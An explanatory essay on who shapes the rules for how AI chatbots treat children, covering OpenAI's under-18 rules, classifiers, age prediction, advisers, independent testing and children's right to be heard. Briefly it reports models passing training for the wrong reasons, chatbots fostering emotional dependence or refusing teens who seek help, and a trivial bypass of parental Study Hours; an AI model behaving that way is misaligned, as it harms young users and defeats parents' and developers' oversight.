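# Whose values count when aligning AI systems that children use

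## What does it mean for someone's values to count in an AI system?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to converse from enormous amounts of text. One model can explain fractions, write a love story and talk a user through a bad evening. The company behind it has to decide which of these things it should do, for whom and how. Researchers call the work of making an AI system behave as intended *alignment*. Somebody still has to choose whose intentions and values the system should follow, because the term doesn't specify them.

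Deciding whose values count is harder when children use the system. Children use chatbots in large numbers, but adults write the rules, and parents and schools are responsible for much of what happens to a child. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which defines a child as anyone under 18, gives children a right to be heard on matters that affect them. (A teen here is someone aged 13 to 17.) People disagree about whether that right applies to how a chatbot behaves, and about how much weight a child's view should have against the claims of parents, schools and developers.

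### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 have used a chatbot, based on a March survey of 1,204 children. The share was 58% at ages 9 to 12 and 77% at 16 and 17. In October, the same advocacy group published a second survey, of 1,211 children, which asked about free time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) breaks the results down by year of age: 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. Among teens, 47% did so at least weekly.

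Other surveys found different rates of chatbot use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that a majority of teens were already using chatbots in autumn 2025, and Courthouse News Service's *Survey* (2026) gives Pew's figure as 64% of 1,458 teens. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the JED Foundation, a mental health group, found a rate of 90% among 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. That is so far above the other figures that differences in sampling and wording probably explain much of the gap.

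Among children in the March survey who used any kind of AI, including search summaries, the most common uses were fun (89%) and schoolwork (85%). More than half (57%) had asked about their health or body, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems. Estimates of emotional use vary widely depending on the question. In Britain, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI, and that 11% have used it as someone to talk to or as a friend. JED asked a broader question, and nearly two-thirds of the students it surveyed used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Students who turned to AI in distress also reported worse mental health, though JED's head of research told NPR that the data cannot establish which causes the other.

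The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, and eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* gives the same limit for ChatGPT. A large group of 9-to-12-year-olds already use these products despite the limit, and the rules that developers write for users aged 13 to 17 do not mention them.

### One rule, from the page to the reply

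In December 2025, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted a rule that a chatbot should not act as a romantic partner to a teen. The rule is part of its Under-18 Principles, which govern behaviour towards users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists romantic role-play among the areas that call for extra care. According to CW Pakistan, the chatbot may not play a teen's girlfriend or boyfriend, or describe physical intimacy, even in a story. Turning this written rule into what a 15-year-old reads on a screen takes several steps, and somebody exercises judgment at each of them.

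The first is the drafting. The Under-18 Principles are part of OpenAI's Model Spec. A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The drafters also decide how firmly each rule binds. Some rules are defaults, which apply unless someone entitled to change them does so. For instance, a user who asks for a mocking tone will usually get one, despite a general policy against abuse. Others are hard rules that no user or outside developer can override, and OpenAI places the under-18 safeguards among these, so a teen cannot get the romance rule lifted by asking. Someone had to decide that, and also decide that the rule should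 treat 13- and 17-year-olds alike and cover fiction.

The next step is training. The Model Spec is mainly for human readers, and OpenAI does not publish every step it takes to turn the text into model behaviour. A common method in the field is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. For the romance rule, a trainer might write a prompt in which a lonely 14-year-old asks for a boyfriend, and a rater would then choose between a brisk refusal and a warm one. The rule does not specify how warm is too warm, so the model learns from the rater's own judgement. Autenrieth (2026) makes the general point in *How AI Systems Think About Education* that a model's values depend on its raters' preferences and on the structure of the training.

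Training can also fail to produce the intended behavior. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec: training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, it can never cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. As a hypothetical example, a model might learn to refuse requests that contain the word "boyfriend" but continue when a teen builds up the romance gradually.

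Partly for this reason, developers add separate filters. A content policy sets out which material a system may produce or allow, and a classifier, usually a second model, checks text against it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made teen policies for outside developers, including one on romantic or violent role-play. In it, the company concedes that a classifier needs a clear definition of what to catch, and that even experienced teams struggle to write one. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, a research group, advised on what the policies should restrict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which describes the classifier that reads these policies, the developer who installs the classifier decides what happens after a match.

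An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CR4T* that most safeguards rest on adult norms, and that simply blocking a reply can cut off a teen who was looking for help. They propose an extra layer that sorts the teen's message into one of five risk areas, lets the model draft an answer, and checks the draft for both unsafe content and refusal. If the draft fails, the layer rewrites it to remove the risky part and add guidance. In their tests, the sorting step picked the right area about 85% of the time, so some messages would get the wrong kind of rewrite. Two developers who both accept the romance rule could thus give the same teen different experiences, with one chatbot refusing to answer and the other talking with her about why she wanted a boyfriend from a chatbot.

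All of this depends on the system treating the user as a teen. Since August 2026, OpenAI has run a separate version of its product for teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, is placed in it automatically. When the system is unsure, it assumes the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) calls this "the safer route" and promises adults a way to prove their age. This choice burdens adults whom the system mistakes for children. A looser threshold would shift the burden to teens whom the system mistakes for adults, and better engineering cannot settle which mistake is worse.

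Finally, values can enter through product settings. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the teen version of the chatbot must avoid romantic language and must not imply that it has feelings. Families can adjust other settings. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) lists controls that let parents set quiet hours, switch off voice mode, or turn on Study Mode, which guides a student through a problem instead of giving the answer. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) notes that either a parent or the teen can set the hours when Study Mode turns on automatically.

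Suppose a 15-year-old asks the chatbot to be her boyfriend for the evening, as a story. If everything works, the age system has put her in the teen version, the model declines the part, the classifier finds nothing wrong with the draft, and she reads an offer to help her write the story in the third person. In practice these steps are less reliable. Common Sense Media tested the teen version in autumn 2026 and found that guardrails OpenAI had promised were not working (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Common Sense Media campaigns on child safety and has an interest in finding faults, but it had also helped OpenAI with its teen policies that year, so it is hard to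 dismiss as a hostile outsider. Anyone who wants a say over how chatbots treat teens would therefore need influence over more than the wording of the Spec.

### Three ways for a child to count

A child can count in these decisions because someone protects her interests. A developer can work out what is good for teens and write the rule accordingly without consulting them. A child can also count because someone treats her views as evidence. The developer asks teens what they think and considers their answers but can still decide against them, which gives teens a consultative voice. Finally, a child can have an authoritative voice, which means that she shares in the decision and that what she and other children say wholly or partly settles it.

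A developer could set the romance rule in any of these three ways. It might ban romantic role-play because psychologists warn of dependence. It might first interview two hundred teens, learn that many only want help with fan fiction, and narrow the ban. Or it might give a panel of teens a binding vote on whether to exempt fiction.

What OpenAI has published about the actual rule fits the first description. In its December 2025 announcement, the company says that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, and it mentions an expert council and a network of physicians, but it names no teens. OpenAI may have consulted some without saying so. In July 2026 it wrote that it works closely with teens, among others, but it did not say what they had changed. The rule may still be a good one, because a ban that keeps a lonely 13-year-old from falling in love with a chatbot protects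 her whether or not anyone consulted her.

A company could also use teens' views as evidence without serving their interests, for example by studying their tastes to keep them chatting longer. Behaviour is poor evidence of views, because a teen who keeps up a romantic role-play for an hour has shown an appetite for it but may not think the rules should allow it. Teens already have a little authority, since a parent can link a teen's ChatGPT account only with the teen's permission. But the teen decides only whether their own account is linked, and has no say over the rule itself.

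### Why "align it to the user" does not settle the matter

A simple answer is that the user's values should count. OpenAI comes close to this in places. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the Spec around five values, and the company calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation. But user intent still has limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

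Adults still have a lot of freedom, and the usual justification is that they answer for their own choices. That justification is weaker for a child. What a 14-year-old asks for at one in the morning may differ from what she would want on a calmer day, and both may differ from what is good for her. She may also misjudge the AI she is talking to. Only 35% of the children in Common Sense Media's March survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Adults might do no better on that question, so the figure doesn't show that children are worse judges than their parents, but it is a reason not to treat a child's request as conclusive evidence of her interests.

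A child's conversation with an AI system also involves people other than the child. Suppose a father has turned on Study Mode and his daughter asks for the answer to question four. She is the user, he has given an instruction about her, and her school may have a homework policy that neither of them has read. A system that follows "the user" gives the daughter the answer. If it follows the father instead, someone has ranked parents above children on homework, and would have to say whether that ranking also applies when she asks about contraception.

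An AI system could be aligned to a child's interests instead of the child's requests, but someone then has to decide what those interests are, and experts disagree. Autenrieth asked 23 specialists in education and related fields to rate 48 principles for AI in teaching. They reached consensus on 29, but on none of the four that concerned emotion and the senses. In a later round, 17 of them considered how an AI should respond to a student under stress. One wanted it to give emotional support directly, eight wanted it to notice the stress and refer the student to a human, and eight thought both responses could be appropriate. Autenrieth then had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, choose between pairs of teaching scenarios more than 100,000 times. Its choices were consistent on the points the experts contested, and favoured emotional responsiveness. The panel was small and the model is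 no longer new, but the problem is general. When adults disagree about what is good for a student, a model's training still determines how it responds.

Adults responsible for a child's welfare also lack information that the child has. In the March survey, 17% of children who used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something they felt was not okay or not meant for their age. A third of those children told a trusted adult. So even someone who cares only about protection, and sees no case for giving children a vote, has a reason to ask them.

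## Who wrote today's rules for under-18 users?

Employees of AI companies wrote today's rules for under-18 users, with advice from outside experts the companies chose. OpenAI's rules probably apply to the most children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites a 2026 survey in which 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 mentioned ChatGPT, by far the highest share for any consumer chatbot. OpenAI has named many of its advisers in a series of announcements, so outsiders can see roughly who contributed to what.

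### What the Under-18 Principles require

OpenAI built its December 2025 principles on four commitments. The model should put a teen's safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals. It should encourage offline relationships and point teens towards people and services they can trust. It should treat teens as teens, which OpenAI says means neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults. It should be clear about what teens can expect from it.

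Safety comes first among these commitments, and the other three are unranked. Suppose a 16-year-old asks what happens when people mix alcohol with a certain pill. Treating her as a teen seems to call for a straight answer, since a vague one would be condescending and might send her to a worse source. But if the model infers that she plans to try it, safety takes priority, and she may get a shorter answer and a suggestion to talk to someone. How frank an answer she gets therefore depends on the model's threshold for treating a question as dangerous, which the four commitments don't set.

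Besides romantic role-play, the principles call for extra care with suicide and self-harm, explicit material, dangerous activities or substances, eating disorders and body image, and secrets about unsafe behaviour. A girl who has stopped eating and wants help hiding it from her mother would raise at least two of these concerns. In such conversations, the model should offer safer alternatives, encourage the teen to find support offline, and urge them to contact emergency services if the danger is imminent.

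OpenAI tightened the rules in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The revised rules cover how the model talks about itself as well as role-play. The model should not use romantic language, hint that it has feelings or consciousness, or encourage a teen to depend on it emotionally. The Youth AI Safety Institute quotes some of the detailed wording, under which the model should not suggest "that it has personal feelings for a U18 user" or "imply embodiment through physical behaviors or presence". The model should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic.

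The ban on encouraging dependence is harder to apply than the August rule. If a 14-year-old writes that she missed the chatbot at school and asks whether it missed her, the reply "I missed you too" would break the August rule, even though nobody is role-playing. So would "I'm right here next to you", because the model has no body. But a chatbot that is patient, flattering and available at midnight might make a teen dependent on it without producing a single sentence that a rater would mark as wrong.

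On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around its five values. Newsroom America lists many changes, including an updated chain of command (the rules for resolving conflicts between instructions), a subsection on using context such as earlier conversations, and the retirement of most detailed style guidance, but none concerns users under 18. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, and judged the versions similar in philosophy and in practice. The under-18 safeguards are therefore probably still rules that no user can override.

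OpenAI applies the general parts of the Spec to users of all ages and treats the Under-18 Principles as a guide to applying them to teens. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the revised Spec warns that a model undermines a person's agency and risks paternalism when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model should also now adapt its style to what people prefer. Both points favour using an affectionate tone with an adult who likes it, but with a 14-year-old who likes the same tone, the under-18 rules limit how far the model can follow her preference, based on the commitment to safety.

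OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. Teens could presumably respond too, although OpenAI did not address them in particular.

### The controls around the text

The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a bundle of features, including prompts, settings and classifiers, that switches on for accounts known or suspected to belong to teens. It is not a separate app or model. OpenAI estimates a user's age with a machine learning model that considers the age of the account, the hours when the person is active, their patterns of use, the topics they discuss and the age they gave.

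Once the system places a teen in this version, she cannot opt out of its protections, which O'Leary (2026) describes in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* as part of the baseline experience. One is a filter labelled "Reduce sensitive content", which is on by default and cannot be turned off by a teen. O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote in support of California's SB 1119, a bill that would require companies to determine users' ages, look for safety risks before release and undergo independent audits. State legislators were also drafting rules for these products, with OpenAI's encouragement.

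Elgan (2026) points out in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that parents who link their account to a teen's gain some control but cannot read the conversations. They can use Quiet Hours to block access at set times. OpenAI also notifies them in a few high-risk situations, including signs of possible self-harm. In July 2026 it added cases in which it deactivates a teen's account over violent threats or acts of violence online, and in August it added eating disorders. It limits what each notification reveals, partly to respect the teen's privacy.

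Since July, parents have also been able to make Study Mode the default in every new chat. In August, OpenAI added a reminder that steers teens towards Study Mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. The reminder reflects a view about how students should learn, and it applies even if neither the teen nor her parents asked for it.

OpenAI continues to revise what the teen version of ChatGPT may say. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that on 30 October the company announced plans to filter more operational detail about weapons and security systems, even when nothing in a teen's prompt suggests harmful intent. Teens can still ask how to prevent or de-escalate violence, but a 16-year-old writing a heist story may find the chatbot less helpful than before. OpenAI evidently considers this trade-off worthwhile,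 though some teens and English teachers might disagree.

OpenAI's rules also reach products it does not run. Its March 2026 policies for other developers cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. The initial set has no separate entry for self-harm or requests to keep secrets, two areas marked for extra care in the Under-18 Principles. OpenAI drafted the policies, and two outside organisations helped refine them. OpenAI calls them a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. It also released them as open source so that anyone can suggest changes. A teen using a small company's homework app could therefore be subject to an OpenAI policy that the company has edited.

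### Whom OpenAI names as its advisers

The American Psychological Association (APA) is the only outside body that OpenAI names as having reviewed a draft of the Under-18 Principles, and OpenAI has not said what it changed as a result. In the December announcement, Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, urged developers to take a more protective approach for younger users and said that adults should thoroughly supervise young people's experiences with AI. If he meant that a 13-year-old needs more protection than a 17-year-old, the principles do not match his advice, since they set one standard for the whole age group.

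OpenAI credits its other advisers mainly with work on the product. It set up the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to help define healthy interaction with AI at all ages, and the council informed the parental controls and notifications. The company's physician network helps evaluate how models behave, including how well they recognise distress. Teachers, scientists and pedagogy specialists worked on Study Mode. Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence, advised on features including the violence notifications. The APA's role has since grown, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (August 2026).

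| Announcement | Outside advisers and partners | What it reports about teens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025: Under-18 Principles | APA; Expert Council on Well-Being and AI; physician network; ConnectSafely, which reviewed guidance for families | No teens named as consulted |
| OpenAI, March 2026: policies for other developers | Common Sense Media; everyone.ai | No teens named as consulted |
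| OpenAI, July 2026: overview of teen safeguards | APA; Expert Council; physician network; American Federation of Teachers; Moonshot; Common Sense Media; everyone.ai; Family Online Safety Institute | OpenAI works closely with teens and collaborates with students |
| OpenAI, 6 August 2026: work with the APA | APA; more than 260 mental health experts | "Youth representatives" attended an earlier meeting; OpenAI plans to convene teens |
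| OpenAI, 18 August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens | Teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts, for Study Mode; CodeAI, an education partner | Profiles of teens who built things with ChatGPT |

Common Sense Media and everyone.ai seem to have had the most detailed influence on any published text. OpenAI says they advised on the scope of the developer policies, improved the structure of the prompts and refined the edge cases. Much of a rule's meaning depends on how it handles edge cases, such as whether a ban on romantic role-play covers a student rehearsing Juliet's lines with a chatbot. A teen in a school play might have useful input on that decision.

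### What OpenAI says about teens' part

In July 2026, OpenAI said it works closely with teens, parents, teachers, mental health specialists, governments and several other groups. It said these partnerships help it understand young people's needs, identify new risks and evaluate its safeguards. The statement describes the groups' work collectively, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these tasks the teens helped with. They might have tested a safeguard before release or described their homework habits in an interview.

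The August announcement about the APA is more specific. Earlier in 2026 the two organisations hosted a meeting for researchers, clinicians, educators, leaders of mental health organisations and "youth representatives", who could have been teens or adults speaking for youth organisations. The participants discussed where young people lack support and where AI might responsibly help them find it.

OpenAI now plans to work with the APA to bring together teens, families, clinicians and school psychologists. It wants to learn how young people use AI, how questions about AI come up in schools, therapy and families, and where current systems fall short. The company calls it essential that people with lived experience shape this work, and says the work can help inform stronger safeguards over time. In practice, OpenAI would consult teens mainly about their own lives. The plan does not include showing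 them a draft of the rules, which OpenAI did show to the APA.

The plan also came too late to have had much influence on the current rules. OpenAI announced it on 6 August, when the meetings had yet to be arranged, and launched ChatGPT for Teens, with the stricter under-18 rules, on 18 August. The meetings may still shape the next revision.

OpenAI has publicly credited adult organisations, but no teens, with reviewing or shaping particular rules. This doesn't prove that it wrote the rules without asking teens. Companies often test products on users without publishing the details, and they have good reason to keep minors' names out of an announcement. Common Sense Media, which regularly surveys children, may also have passed on teens' views.

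OpenAI argues in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that responsibility for making AI safe should not fall primarily on parents or young people, and gives this as a reason for taking on most of it itself. That is a reasonable view of who should do the work and take the blame when a safeguard fails. But it doesn't settle whether teens should have a say in what counts as safe, because a company can accept full responsibility and still ask them.

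### Criticism of the rules, and OpenAI's reply

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Common Sense Media, which OpenAI consulted. In March 2026 the organisation's Robbie Torney praised the developer policies as "a meaningful safety floor". In August he and Jenny Radesky listed their doubts about ChatGPT for Teens in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They welcomed the idea of a distinct experience for minors but withheld judgement on whether this one worked.

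Torney and Radesky also question the settings that let a teen make the chatbot's style "friendly" and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm. The August rules forbid the model to imply that it has feelings or to encourage dependence. OpenAI presents the choice of voices and colours as a way to make the product feel personal while keeping it distinct from a human relationship. Torney and Radesky reply that a warm, customisable voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model claims about itself. They had no evidence that the settings had this effect and said they would need to test it. But they had found a real gap in the rules, because a model can sound as if it adores the user without making any forbidden claim.

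The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published its test results in October. It had run a full set of prompts in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, for more than 4,000 in all, which makes it easier to tell what the new version changed. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections did not hold up, and some got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted, and it still talked like a friend to teens who treated it as a person. Students could delete a short prefix from the message box to leave the Study Hours a parent had set.

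Age prediction failed as well. Test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version over many days, even when the tester said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The wording of the Under-18 Principles may therefore make no difference for a teen who signs up as an adult. Tom Siegel, the Institute's executive director, said the group recommends that teens not use the product, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

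OpenAI disputed the findings. EconoTimes reports that the company told the Associated Press the testers may have finished much of their work before the parental controls took full effect. That objection bears on the Institute's most alarming result, which is that no parent account received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute infers that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of what a teen says. But the controls had also had more time to take effect on older accounts, so the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation too. On either explanation, parents might not be alerted to a crisis that occurs soon after they link an account. A delay in activating the controls would not explain the missed referrals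 or the friend-like talk, which depend on the model's replies.

The Institute takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence. If anything, that funding would give it a reason to be lenient.

Elgan has a different objection to the rules. He reads the teen version as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to for adults. OpenAI could answer that adults are entitled to take more risks, but some of the August rules seem to have little to do with age. A lonely 40-year-old can also come to believe that a chatbot loves him, and if that is bad for him, his age alone does not explain why the model is allowed to encourage it.

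### How other developers treat minors

Anthropic allows only adults to use its own chatbot, Claude. In December 2025 the company was already flagging chats in which users said they were under 18 and was developing ways to detect younger users from subtler cues, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Tightens Teen Rules for ChatGPT and Tests Age Prediction*. It disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A 15-year-old who likes Claude therefore has no teen version to complain about and could object only to being excluded. Anthropic has little commercial reason to ask for her opinion, since it does not want her as a customer. It does let other companies build Claude into products for minors if they add safeguards, so children can still use Claude elsewhere.

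Google, by contrast, began in 2025 to open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, its parental control service. Parents can switch the chatbot off. Instead of Google setting a fixed minimum age, parents mainly decide whether a young child may use the chatbot, though Google still decides how it behaves.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document, the "Content Risk Standards", that permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the temporary measures the company then announced. It would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation and talk of self-harm with minors, and would keep minors away from custom chatbots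 that other users had designed for sexual role-play. Reporters had a more visible effect on the rules than any parent, psychologist or child, but only because they had seen the text, which is one practical argument for publishing such documents.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would stop allowing anyone under 18 to hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The company said it had weighed news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It apologised to teens for taking the feature away, but did not list them among those whose feedback led to the decision.

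## Do children have a right to be heard on these rules?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to be heard. Governments that have ratified the Convention must let children express views on matters that affect them and take those views seriously. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a 14-year-old affects her, so children in almost every country have a good claim to be heard on such rules. But their claim is against their governments, and it applies to companies mainly through national law. The United States, home to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, has never ratified the Convention.

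### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is two paragraphs long, and most of the detail comes from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 12, The right of the child to be heard* (2009). The Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors how states apply the Convention. Courts and governments consult its general comments, but unlike the treaty, the comments are not binding.

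The right belongs to every child "capable of forming his or her own views". The Committee says adults must presume that a child has this capacity rather than require her to prove it. The Committee sets no minimum age and discourages states from setting one. A child also does not need to know everything about the subject. A 12-year-old who cannot explain how a language model works can still have a view on whether a chatbot should tell her parents what she wrote. The right therefore covers the 9-to-12-year-olds who use chatbots despite the age limit.

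Children must also be able to express their views "freely". The Committee interprets this to mean that no one may pressure or manipulate a child, and that a child may decline to give a view. Adults have to explain the options and their likely consequences beforehand. If a company asked teens about a draft rule through its own chatbot, it would have to make sure the chatbot did not steer them toward an answer.

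The right covers "all matters affecting the child". The drafters of the Convention rejected a proposal to list the matters, and they added the words "affecting the child" to make clear that they did not intend a general political mandate. The Committee nonetheless wants states to listen wherever children's perspective "can enhance the quality of solutions", which could include almost anything if taken literally. UNICEF (2026), the UN's children's agency, estimated from data on 10 countries that at least 20 million children had used AI, and that more than 2 million had turned to it for advice on things that worried them. Even on a narrower reading of the right, rules about what a chatbot may say to those children plainly affect them, though a rule on how a model formats spreadsheets for accountants probably does not.

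The hardest phrase is "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". Because the phrase pairs age with maturity, the Committee infers that age alone cannot decide how much a view counts, since understanding also depends on experience, information and support. It defines maturity as the ability to understand and assess the implications of a particular matter, and it wants adults to judge this case by case. They should take more care over the assessment the more a decision affects the child's life. If the child can form a view "in a reasonable and independent manner", decision-makers must treat that view as "a significant factor in the settlement of the issue" and then tell her the outcome and how they considered her view.

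That last condition gives adults a lot of discretion. The Committee presumes that children can form views, but somebody still has to judge whether a view is reasonable, and an adult who dislikes it may be tempted to judge it unreasonable. Lothar Krappmann, a former member of the Committee, asked whether the right to be heard is a right to decide or a right to influence a decision (cited in Molloy, 2024, *The Committee on the Rights of the Child and Article 12*). On the Committee's account, it is a right to influence, with a duty on decision-makers to consider the child's view properly and explain the result. States may go further and give children authority over some decisions. For example, the Committee welcomes laws that set an age at which a child can consent to medical treatment.

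### Where the other articles pull in different directions

Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in decisions about children. The Committee sees "no tension" between this and Article 12, because Article 3 sets the goal and Article 12 supplies the method for reaching it. This is persuasive about procedure, since adults who never ask a child what she needs will often get it wrong, but less persuasive about outcomes. Suppose most teens a company consults want every conversation kept private, while clinicians advise that alerting a parent can save lives. The company has followed the method but still has to choose, and the Committee does not rank the two considerations, calling both crucially important.

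Children's best interests don't automatically override everything else, either. Article 3 makes them only "a primary consideration", while Article 21 makes them "paramount" in adoption. A developer could therefore give some weight to adults who want fewer restrictions, as long as it had first taken children's interests seriously.

Article 5 protects parents' rights and duties to guide their child, but limits their role according to the child's evolving capacities. As a child learns more, the Committee expects parents to move gradually, at no fixed age, from direction to reminders and advice, and eventually to an exchange on an equal footing. A single standard for everyone from 13 to 17, such as OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, fits that idea poorly unless the model adapts to the teen it is talking to. Similarly, a parental control that suits the parents of a 13-year-old may give the parents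 of a 17-year-old too much power.

Articles 13 and 17 protect freedom of expression and access to information. Under Article 13, a state mostly has to avoid interfering with what children say and read. Article 12 also requires the state to respond to what they say. These rights depend on each other, since a teen can hardly comment on a rule she has never seen or cannot understand.

The Committee applied these articles to technology in its *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*, which covers the digital environment and explicitly includes AI. It says that filters and other safety measures that restrict what children can read must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that children should get an explanation in language suited to their age. The Committee accepts content controls that stop harmful material but opposes using them to restrict children's access to information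 generally. To justify the wider weapons filter it announced in October 2026 under this test, OpenAI would have to show that a narrower filter, which did not block the 16-year-old's heist story, would not protect teens well enough.

Some children's views can conflict with other children's freedoms. If a company consulted 100 teens and 80 wanted its chatbot to refuse all questions about sexuality, the company would have to give that view due weight. But the other 20 would still have a right to information, and the majority's view wouldn't justify restricting it unnecessarily.

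### From one child to children as a group

In General Comment 12, the Committee extends the right to be heard to groups of children, which may be as small as a school class or as large as all the children of a country. This matters for a model specification, which applies to millions of children its drafters will never meet, because much of Article 12 seems written for a child sitting opposite a judge or a doctor. The Committee admits that adults find it harder to assess age and maturity when children speak collectively, but still asks states to make every effort to hear them. It also says that when a decision affects many children's interests, heads of institutions and public authorities should give those children a chance to be heard during planning.

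The Committee also sets nine requirements for hearing children's views. Participation must be transparent, voluntary, respectful, relevant to children's lives, child-friendly, inclusive, supported by training, safe and accountable. To be transparent, adults have to tell children at the start how much their views could change. Respect and relevance mean that children can raise their own issues as well as answer the adults' questions. Accountability means telling children how adults interpreted and used what they said, and letting them challenge the interpretation where necessary. The Committee wants participation to be a continuing process, and warns states against tokenism, in which adults ask for children's views but give them little or no chance to affect the decision.

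OpenAI's planned meetings with teens and the American Psychological Association could meet this standard, but only if the teens learn beforehand what is open to change and afterwards what changed. The Committee has also urged governments to deal with children directly, not just through non-governmental organisations. By the same reasoning, a developer can't count consulting Common Sense Media as consulting children, even if the group knows children's views well.

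When the Committee wrote General Comment 25, it tried to follow its own advice by drawing on a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. According to Humanium, a children's rights organisation, the workshops included children with disabilities, migrants and refugees, children living on the street and children in the juvenile justice system. Humanium credits the children with a decisive role in the final text.

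Readers can check part of that claim, because the Committee quotes the children and cites a report of what they said. Adolescents especially wanted free, confidential mental and sexual health services online, and the Committee asks states to ensure confidential access to trustworthy information and counselling. Some children found their parents' approach to technology punitive or too restrictive, and the Committee advises that guidance for parents should favour empathy and respect over prohibition or control. These matches suggest that the children had influence, but child-rights experts might well have recommended the same things without them, so the published text can't show that the children's influence was "decisive".

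### Drafting a self-harm rule with Lundy's model

In 2007 Laura Lundy, a children's rights scholar at Queen's University Belfast, argued that Article 12 requires more than letting children speak. She divided the right into four parts: *space*, a safe opportunity to form and express a view; *voice*, help expressing it; *audience*, people responsible for listening; and *influence*, action by those people on the view where appropriate. Molloy prefers Lundy's model to Roger Hart's ladder of participation, an older scale running from manipulation to decisions that children initiate and share with adults, because Lundy's offers practical steps and treats participation as a right. *Participation and Postpaternalism* (Daly, Purcell and colleagues, 2025) uses Lundy's model to analyse young people's climate action, including court cases and an Irish assembly of children and young people on biodiversity.

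The model also works for a chatbot rule. Suppose a developer is writing a rule for what its chatbot should do when a teen writes that she has been hurting herself. The drafters have to decide when the chatbot mentions a crisis line, how long it keeps talking with her, and whether the system alerts a parent.

To create space, the developer would have to reach teens who have been in this situation. They know best how a reply reads at such a moment, but a clumsy interview could also hurt them more than anyone. The Committee warns that a hearing can be traumatic and says adults should not interview a child about harmful events more often than necessary. The developer could work through a mental health service that already knows the teens, and let them answer anonymously and stop whenever they liked. The developer would also want to hear from teens with no history of self-harm, because false alarms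 would affect them too.

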